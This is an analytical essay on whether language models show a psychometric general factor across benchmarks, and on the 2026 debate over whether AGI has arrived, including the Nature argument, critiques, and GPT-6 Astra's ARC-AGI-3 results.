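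Thomson's explanation fits language models because almost every text benchmark requires a model to understand written questions, follow instructions and format its answer correctly. A model that is better at these things will tend to score higher on both history and algebra, even if the other skills it uses for the two subjects are entirely different.

### The first studies of language models

Leaderboards commonly rest on the assumption that every benchmark measures a separate, uncorrelated ability, which *AI Cartography* (2026) describes as naive. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) had already reported evidence against this assumption in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They found that correlations among 27 tasks were mostly positive and averaged 0.56. However, they had data on only 29 models, and their three factors fitted the data poorly.

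The first large study came a year later. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. Many were near-copies, so they cut the sample to 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialist knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with roughly 0.45 to 0.50 when people take tests, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. The four abilities did not separate as the theory predicts. The statistical model that fitted had the general factor plus one factor that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

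Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold instead of a human level of ability. By that definition, even weak models could have it. But Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability" because the scores might reflect achievement (knowledge and skills acquired in training) rather than intelligence. They leave the question open in their abstract, though Krakauer reads the paper as favouring achievement.

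Later studies confirm that scores rise and fall together but disagree on the number of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found one factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance. It treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) found eight factors, and calls its analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)".

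| Study | Models | Tests | Factors kept |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 |

The studies used different tests, models and rules for keeping factors, so these numbers do not measure the same quantity. A study that includes more kinds of task may find more factors.

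### What remains after removing model size

Larger models tend to do better at most things, which could produce a general factor by itself. Kearns examined this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it. Kearns then estimated how the score on each task depends on model size, and calculated how far each model scored above or below that estimate. The average correlation between tasks fell to 0.48 when these differences were used instead of the raw scores.

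Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as the one intelligence researchers find in people. Kearns nevertheless calls the dominant factor illusory, a stand-in for size. His main evidence is a statistical model that includes size, in which the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none dominates. However, he also fitted a version that left size out and only put the scores on a logistic scale. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, so the change of scale was enough to split the dominant factor.

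Another of his experiments counts against the idea that the factors only measure size. Kearns hid one task at a time, estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the best scores on the hidden task. The average squared error was 1.16 with his capability estimates, 1.47 with principal components, and 3.56 with the number of parameters alone, which gave the worst predictions on all 19 tasks.

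Controlling for model size may also remove some of what we want to measure. If larger networks have greater general ability because they are larger, subtracting the effect of size hides a real difference between models.

### The first component before and after reasoning models

Krakauer looked at how the correlations have changed over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, and divided the 22 with complete results on MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval into four periods:

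| Period | Models | Average correlation | Variance in first component |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with reasoning models such as o1. Krakauer suggests that developers had previously all relied on larger networks and more data, which improved every ability together, and that they then began to specialise.

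The last row is very weak evidence for this, as he acknowledges. By a rough calculation, four unrelated tests given to four models would produce a first component with about 60% of the variance on average, because there are so few models. Saturation could also lower the correlations, because once the leading models all score near the top of a test, few differences remain for another test to correlate with.

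A better comparison is between the two middle periods, with seven models in each and GPQA added as a fifth benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. Parallel analysis confirmed one factor in both periods and found no second factor in any analysis with enough models to run it. Krakauer attributes the fall to real differences in how developers built the models, but he does not test whether a 15-point drop is larger than chance would produce with seven models. When he instead added the models one by one to one growing sample, the first component's share on the four-benchmark set never fell below 90%.

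He also argues that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. After he subtracted the first component from the five benchmarks, the average correlation between the remainders was −0.24. But the subtraction produces negative correlations. All five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so a model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero, and vary equally, have an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence of a trade-off, although the positive correlations that remained between some pairs, such as MATH and GPQA, may be informative.

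### One factor or several

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, asked whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that a general index misses. The data came from the 6 July 2026 version of a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis, which tests all models in the same harness. The leaderboard had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model at a particular setting, such as high reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks were based on paid work, including GDPval, which compares the quality of professional work, and τ³-Banking, which tests multi-step banking procedures. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported two failures among the results.

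One of the failures was a structural test, in which Zhu removed the effect of release date and checked whether the economic benchmarks formed their own factor. They did not, since parallel analysis kept only one factor for all 12 benchmarks.

Zhu got a different result by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors extracted from them. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The squared error was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055).

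Both results can be right because the tests set different thresholds. In the scores before date adjustment, the second dimension accounted for 0.91 of the 12 units of variance, or about 8%. To pass parallel analysis, it would have needed more than 1.57 units, or 13%, because random data of this size often come close to that. A dimension too small to pass can still improve predictions. If two models have the same average, but one is better at using tools and the other at recalling facts, a prediction from the average gives both the same banking score. A prediction from several factors can give the model that is better at using tools a higher score. Many small improvements like this can add up to a detectable gain over 96 configurations.

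The gain does not establish a separate economic ability, since the three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better. It disappeared and even reversed when Zhu used predictors based on decision trees, although these were less accurate overall. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three remained among the 11 predictors. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four at once.

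### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research institute Epoch AI uses a single dimension in its Epoch Capabilities Index to rank models that may never have taken the same tests. The index builds on work by Ho and colleagues, who, according to Zhu, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale for 179 models in 2025.

The method treats a benchmark much as item response theory treats a question. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a discrimination, choosing values that bring the expected scores as close as possible to the published ones. If an old model took tests 1 and 2, and a new one took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 place both models on the same scale, and the fitted values predict how the old model would do on test 3.

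Only differences on the scale are meaningful. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a score of zero does not mean zero capability. The method also predicts the same results for any two models with equal capability, even if one is much better at coding and the other at languages. Zhu's predictive test gives some idea of how much a single score misses. A plain average explained most of the differences between models, and three factors added four percentage points.

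An index of this kind requires the scores to be correlated, but the reason for the correlation doesn't matter. The index could be equally accurate whether Spearman's or Thomson's explanation is right for language models.

### From a general factor to general intelligence

Anyone who infers general intelligence from the factor has to rule out other reasons why scores would move together. Release date is an obvious one, since newer models tend to be better at everything. In Krakauer's data it accounts for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA scores. If it were the only thing linking the two benchmarks, they would correlate

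$$\sqrt{0.47\times0.72}\approx0.58$$

The actual correlations between his five benchmarks averaged 0.82, and 0.71 after he removed the trend over time. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Release date strengthens the factor but does not account for all of it. Zhu found a similar drop of about 15 points, but the 95% interval runs from a 33-point drop to a 5-point rise.

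Most developers train on overlapping text from the web, and one that collects or cleans its data better may raise a model's scores in both history and algebra. Developers also work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks, so a company with more money may do better on all of them. Outside researchers cannot subtract these effects as they can subtract those of size or date, because they don't know what went into each model.

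Models are not independent draws from a population either. Many open models are slightly retrained or merged versions of others. If a hundred of them descend from one good model, their scores look like a hundred separate confirmations that the same abilities go together, though most of the evidence comes from that one model. Ilić and Gignac removed many near-copies for this reason. Companies may also hold back models that did badly in their own tests, which would make the published ones an unrepresentative sample.

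Even a factor that survived all these checks would describe differences between models, which may reveal little about how any one model works. Imagine ten companies that each sell a bundle of three separate programs, one for chess, one for translation and one for arithmetic. Richer companies buy better versions of all three. Scores on the three tasks would correlate almost perfectly across the bundles, and a single factor would explain nearly all the variation, even though no bundle contains a general ability. Ten identical copies of a general reasoner would produce no factor, because their scores would not differ.

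The same limitation means that factor analysis cannot show when every model lacks an ability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories in the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues. If every model in a sample scored zero on a test, the scores would have no variance, and including the test would not change the general factor. A sample of models can therefore have a strong general factor even if they all fail completely at something most people can do.

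Krakauer writes that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms". That is correct if "general intelligence" refers only to positive correlations between abilities. People who dispute whether AI has reached general intelligence usually disagree about something else, such as whether a particular system can do most of what a person can. To settle that, they need evidence about the system's range and level of ability.

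### Evidence that would favour a common cause

Krakauer proposes removing the general factor and checking whether the same benchmarks cluster together in successive periods. His result was mixed. Between the two middle periods, the remaining correlation between MATH and GPQA fell from 0.92 to 0.13, while that between GSM8K and GPQA hardly changed, from −0.74 to −0.77. Lasting clusters would suggest that some benchmarks share more than a temporary trend in training. They would not favour Spearman's single cause over Thomson's overlapping processes, because those processes can last just as long.

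Controlled training would be more informative. Researchers could train several hundred small models of the same size, varying the training text so that the amount of mathematics in it is unrelated to the amount of history. If the models that were better at mathematics were still better at history, the reason could not be size, release date, or richer training text overall. Something in the models would have to connect the two abilities, though it might be a set of shared processes rather than a single general ability.

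Researchers would have to intervene on the models' internal workings to separate those possibilities, as Borsboom's causal account of validity also requires. Suppose they find a mechanism that they believe causes the general factor. If there is one common cause, weakening this mechanism should lower scores on all the tests, and most on those with the highest loadings. Strengthening it should improve performance even on tasks that the researchers did not train. If Thomson is right, weakening any small group of processes should lower scores only on the tests that use them. The damage has to be targeted, since crude damage to the whole network would lower every score under either theory. Such experiments are already practical with small language models, though psychologists could never do them on people.

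## The 2026 dispute over whether general intelligence has been reached

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it cannot show whether any of them has reached human level. In February 2026, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence already exists, based on what language models can do (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Critics replied that the evidence was of the wrong kind, that the question was confused, or that no machine could ever be generally intelligent. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did extremely well on a test designed to be easy for people and hard for AI.

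### Chen and colleagues' argument

The argument has roughly five premises:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
2. Humans have general intelligence.
3. We recognise it in other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we should judge machines in the same way.
4. Current language models perform across many fields at a level that would lead us to credit a person with general intelligence.
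5. General intelligence explains this performance better than any rival explanation does.

Chen and colleagues interpret the definition generously. According to Johnson, who summarised the article for the University of California, they look for ability in several domains and strong performance within each. They don't require perfection, mastery of every field, humanlike ways of thinking or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

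They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think leading models have reached the first two levels and that the third is irrelevant because very few people reach it.

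The fifth premise relies on inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence if it were true. A doctor reasons this way when she diagnoses measles from a fever and a rash. The main rival explanation is the "stochastic parrot" hypothesis, that models only recombine patterns from their training text and so must fail at truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models have solved new problems. They accuse sceptics of responding to each success by predicting failure at tasks just beyond what models can currently do.

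They also answer objections about what models lack. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophers' news site Daily Nous, and the comments below it quote several of these answers. One is that the Oracle of Delphi, like the models, seldom acted unless asked. Another is that lacking a body doesn't rule out intelligence, since we would credit an alien with intelligence even if it spoke to us only by radio. To the objection that models need far more data than a child does, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year.

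The philosopher Daniel Story objects in the comments that the article changes its definition. It first defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve moving a body, then treats requiring a body as a bias in favour of humans. The alien on the radio may well be intelligent, but it falls short of doing almost everything a human can.

Answering the objections one at a time also fails to address their combined effect. A person can be paralysed, or learn slowly, or have a poor memory, and still be intelligent, but it doesn't follow that a system with all of these limitations at once can do almost all human cognitive tasks. The chess example is also less helpful than it looks, because many people would call the faster learner more intelligent even though the two masters play equally well. Chollet would agree with them, since he defines intelligence as efficiency in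 learning new skills.

### What the Turing test measured

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In March 2025 researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that judges had taken OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran that study (Leon Bergen, one of the *Nature* authors, is a different person). Each judge chatted by text with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. If judges can't tell the difference, they should pick the AI half the time. A score of 73% means they picked the real person only 27% of the time.

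| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a humanlike character | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the character | 21% |

The study was randomised and preregistered, so the 73% is a sound result about imitation, but it is much weaker evidence of intelligence. GPT-4.5 passed only when its instructions described a character to play. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, although it can write programs and ELIZA could only turn people's remarks back into questions. Most of the people who played against GPT-4.5 lost, so losing this game does not show a lack of general intelligence.

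Chen and colleagues use the result as one piece of evidence among many, and a generally intelligent system should at least be able to hold a good conversation. But they also appeal to Turing, who they think would have accepted their conclusion. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that he would have, in another comment on Daily Nous. Turing's paper asks whether machines can think, and it uses the word "intelligence" only once after the title.

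### Other explanations for the same behaviour

Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, objects there to the third premise. He agrees that we infer intelligence from behaviour, but says that an inference to the best explanation has to take account of everything we know, including what produced the behaviour. For example, we can recognise fruit in a grocery shop at a glance, but if we knew that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, we would be right to look more closely.

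Likelihood ratios show why he is right. Suppose that people and models with real legal skill both pass a law exam 80% of the time. People without that skill pass perhaps 5% of the time, because they can't memorise enough old questions to do well, while models without it pass perhaps 50% of the time because they have read far more. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 16 for a person but only 1.6 for a model, so demanding more evidence from the model is reasonable and not a prejudice against machines.

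Maudlin also argues that a large enough look-up table could produce all the right outputs without being intelligent. This refutes any definition of intelligence as behaviour alone, but it doesn't refute inferring intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, because nobody thinks such a table is a likely explanation of what models do. Maudlin replies that the table's size is irrelevant, and that language models show an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table. But this second claim assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the two sides disagree about.

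Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, makes a different objection. He argues that although we don't fully know how human minds work, we know that language models work by statistically optimised prediction of the next piece of text. He thinks this is enough to explain their behaviour without intelligence. To establish general intelligence, he says, someone would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

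No computer could pass that test, however capable, because its program and data always explain what it does. A complete account of someone's brain cells would likewise explain her chess moves without showing that she can't play chess. We can also know that developers trained a model to predict text without knowing what it learned in order to predict well. In Johnson's report, Leon Bergen says researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

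### Why success on benchmarks may not show generality

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus dispute the fourth premise in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*. They argue that a benchmark isolates a narrow skill and removes most of its real-world context, so high scores on many benchmarks do not show how a system copes when the situation is new, the evidence is uncertain or the goal changes. Developers also train models on material very similar to the tests.

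They compare this with a 1964 study in which pigeons learned to tell whether a photograph had people in it, even when they had never seen the photograph before. The birds had generalised, but nobody would conclude that they could reason flexibly about people.

Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often agreed, but people and models used different criteria. When the evidence about a controversial source was mixed or incomplete, people often became less confident or declined to judge. The models tended to give a confident verdict, even when the text in front of them described the evidence as uncertain. A test of accuracy on clear cases would not have shown this difference.

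Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. This forecast for the whole economy depends on how much firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. Even very capable AI could add little to productivity if firms don't know how to use it.

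Marcus and his co-authors say that people like Chen have weakened the original meaning of AGI, and they object to definitions based on economically useful work. But the earliest known use of the term, by Gubrud in 1997, already referred to work that requires human intelligence. Marcus and his co-authors also argue that behaviour is not enough to establish general intelligence, yet they rely on Legg and Hutter's definition, which considers only an agent's results.

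Researchers can test the remaining claims, which are about performance. Marcus and his co-authors say that current systems lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and check their work. If so, the models fall short of doing almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and the fourth premise is false as stated.

### Whether the question has an answer

In *Turing cycles*, the philosopher P. D. Magnus thinks the question of whether AI has human-level intelligence is more of a problem than the argument. He describes human-level intelligence as a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and says the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake such a collection for a single thing. His answer is yes in one sense and no in another. He adds that the word AGI makes people think of superintelligence and film robots, even though Chen and colleagues explicitly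 set superintelligence aside.

Their partial reply is that we can recognise clear cases without an exact threshold, which they admit would be arbitrary. For example, a person is generally intelligent and a pocket calculator isn't. Many vague words, such as "tall" and "bald", work the same way.

But "tall" is vague along only one dimension, since whether someone is tall depends only on their height. Abilities vary along many dimensions. In the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. Neither the person nor the calculator has a profile like this, so these clear cases help little in classifying GPT-5. Magnus's objection would be much weaker against a system that matched people at everything, because every sensible way of weighing the abilities would then give the same answer.

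### ARC-AGI-3

Another explanation fits most of the evidence in the *Nature* article about as well as general intelligence does. A model might have many separate skills, each learned from plenty of examples. It would do well at law, mathematics and conversation, which are common in the training data, but badly at anything unlike its training. Chollet's ARC tests are intended to distinguish general intelligence from such a collection of skills.

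In the original ARC, the solver had to work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on it in December 2024, using a very large amount of computation. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, places the system in a small unfamiliar environment, rather like a video game without instructions. The system must explore, work out the goal and how the environment behaves, then plan its actions.

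People solved every environment, while the best model scored about 0.5%. The score depends on efficiency as well as success, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the model completed one environment in 200. The result still favoured the rival explanation, and it came a month after Chen and colleagues had called the evidence clear. Their claim was about the models of that time, so later progress can't justify it.

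On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

A model sends many requests in one environment because it has to act, see what happens and act again. The standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the adapter uses OpenAI's own features to manage the context. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (roughly, "When will AGI really have arrived?"), explains that the adapter lets Astra keep its hidden reasoning between requests and compress the record of its earlier exploration, so it can build on what it has found.

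Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that rival developers can't use the adapter and reports complaints that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. 吴 takes a more moderate view, arguing that the adapter isn't cheating, because real AI products use memory and tools, but that 62.7% is closer to a measurement of the model, while 99.9% measures a complete system built for the purpose.

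Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness score is better for ranking Astra against other companies' models, because they all work under the same conditions. There is a good case for using the adapter score to compare Astra with people, who remember what they were thinking a minute ago and would surely do worse if they had to reconstruct it before every move. As 吴 and others describe it, the adapter supplies memory but no hints about the puzzles.

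Live Science reports that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the people who solved them. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the rival explanation, that models fail whenever a task is unfamiliar, and even the 62.7% figure is hard to reconcile with it.

A narrower explanation of Astra's performance is still possible. Once the test's format was public, a developer could have trained a model on thousands of similar games, and held-out environments don't protect against that. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did this because its training data are secret. Astra may also be good at small, rule-bound worlds that respond immediately but much worse where the rules are unclear and consequences take weeks to appear.

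### What OpenAI claimed and what ARC Prize did not

At the press conference for Astra's release, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era. A journalist asked whether OpenAI was formally announcing that it had achieved AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) (roughly, "GPT-6 is already this strong, so why won't we call it AGI?"), he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a mission or a spiritual idea. The agreement used to include a provision that would take effect if AGI was achieved, but the companies have replaced it with a fixed term.

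In an interview, Brockman was more direct: "For me personally, I do think we're there." A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

OpenAI does have a definition. Its charter of 2018 describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. ARC-AGI-3 has almost no bearing on that, because nobody pays people to solve its puzzles. The results that 吴 collects from other tests are more relevant:

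| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---:|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Something close to real office processes | 41.4% |

吴 concludes that Astra rivals or beats people when the rules are clear and software can check the answer, but still often fails when the work is long and the goal is vague. The results fit this pattern, but they come from different tests with different scales of difficulty. Skilled people might also score 41.4% on AutomationBench. Testing the charter's claim would require giving people the same work.

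ARC Prize praised Astra but did not call it AGI. The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested and "a meaningful step change". The foundation doesn't regard a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI. The test's environments are closed and deterministic, meaning the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and the real world is more complicated. Live Science quotes the foundation as saying it had made its position clear when it launched the test. If so, it did not adopt that position in response to a model passing.

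Huxiu argues that AGI hasn't been reached, because the disagreement would have stopped if it had. This doesn't follow, because people who define AGI differently can disagree about whether a system qualifies even if they agree on every fact about it.

### The argument that AGI is impossible

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that AGI is mathematically impossible and rejects the idea that test scores could show a machine to be generally intelligent.

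Their argument depends on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following a single case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all possible cases. They take an example of a process that isn't from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies your wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over everyone who might play, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, so her wealth changes each round by a factor of

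$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds the average over all possible players is about 130 times the original stake, while the typical player has about half a percent of hers left.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic, with no stable pattern for a mathematical model to capture, and that computers can only run mathematical models. Machine learning also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which they say is never true of human life. They conclude that no machine could learn to behave intelligently in human surroundings.

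The conclusion is much stronger than the argument supports. If the distribution changes, learning theory no longer guarantees that a system will do well, but the system may still do well. The authors themselves say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation. It presumably does this without a complete mathematical model of the world, so they need to explain why a machine would need one.

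They are more convincing when they rebut the argument that AGI must be possible because a brain is a physical system and a computer can simulate any physical system. Such a simulation would require the exact starting state of some $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody could ever measure. But this rules out only one route to AGI. It may be possible to build AGI without simulating a brain, just as engineers built aeroplanes without simulating a bird.

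Landgrebe and Smith then turn to benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults, and leading systems scored nearly 80% on it. In February OpenAI stopped using it after auditing 138 problems that a strong model had often failed and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Leading models initially scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built partly on private code, although its tasks are also harder.

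Memorised solutions make a score too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes it too low. Landgrebe and Smith conclude from the audits that faulty benchmarks weaken the case that models are generally intelligent, but are not evidence that AGI is impossible.

Their one prediction is that machines will fail if testers keep producing new non-ergodic data, hold it out of training and stop developers from optimising for the test. Their reason is that machines can't cope with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. Taken literally, this claim is already false, because almost any long question is a new sequence and models answer many of them correctly.

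ARC-AGI-3 meets part of their description, since its environments are new and held out. They could answer that its fixed rules make it too regular to count, but then they should say which environments are irregular enough before anyone tests a machine in them. Otherwise they can classify any environment that a machine masters as regular. They also say they are confident that no evaluation can detect reliability in a changing world without becoming a target for developers. If they are right, the test whose result they predict could never take place.

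### Which results would have changed anyone's mind

Chen and colleagues accuse sceptics of moving their criteria, and some have done so. For decades people thought that chess, then quiz shows, then the board game Go would require something like general intelligence, and they changed their minds each time a program won. Changing a criterion in this way can be reasonable. Deep Blue played superb chess and could do nothing else, which showed that the earlier belief about chess was mistaken.

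Lakatos's distinction helps to tell a correction from an excuse, because a correction predicts something new. Marcus and his co-authors now emphasise reliability in unfamiliar conditions, which implies that systems with excellent scores will do badly when left to run something for months. Huxiu describes an AI that managed a San Francisco shop on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This fits the prediction, but new shops run by people lose money too, and nobody ran a comparison.

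Their essay doesn't say how reliable a system would have to be to satisfy them. Marcus was more specific in 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a bet about AGI arriving by 2029 and listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning mathematicians' written proofs into a form a computer can check. Anyone can see whether such predictions come true, though a critic might ask why a generally intelligent system would need to be able to cook.

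Chen and colleagues are open to the same charge. Whenever a critic names something that models can't do, they reply that general intelligence doesn't require it. Their definition allows a few exceptions ("almost all" tasks), but they don't say how many failures would refute their claim. A month later, models failed at a whole class of tasks that people can do, and we can't tell from the definition whether that was enough.

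Chollet has come closest to naming a decisive result in advance. When o3 did well on his original test in December 2024, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. A single such task refutes the claim that a system is an AGI in this sense, and each serious attempt that fails to find one makes the claim more credible.

This criterion explains why he could produce one test after another without changing his standard. It also predicted that, if o3 was not an AGI, it would be possible to build new tests that people found easy and models found hard. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in March, but Astra's score in September means it no longer is, at least for a system that uses the adapter. Showing that Astra isn't an AGI by this standard now requires a different task, and a test of memory is an obvious candidate. Most people could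 still use a notation a week after making it up. Astra invented its own notation while exploring some environments, but according to Huxiu it discarded the notation afterwards and couldn't build on it in later tasks.
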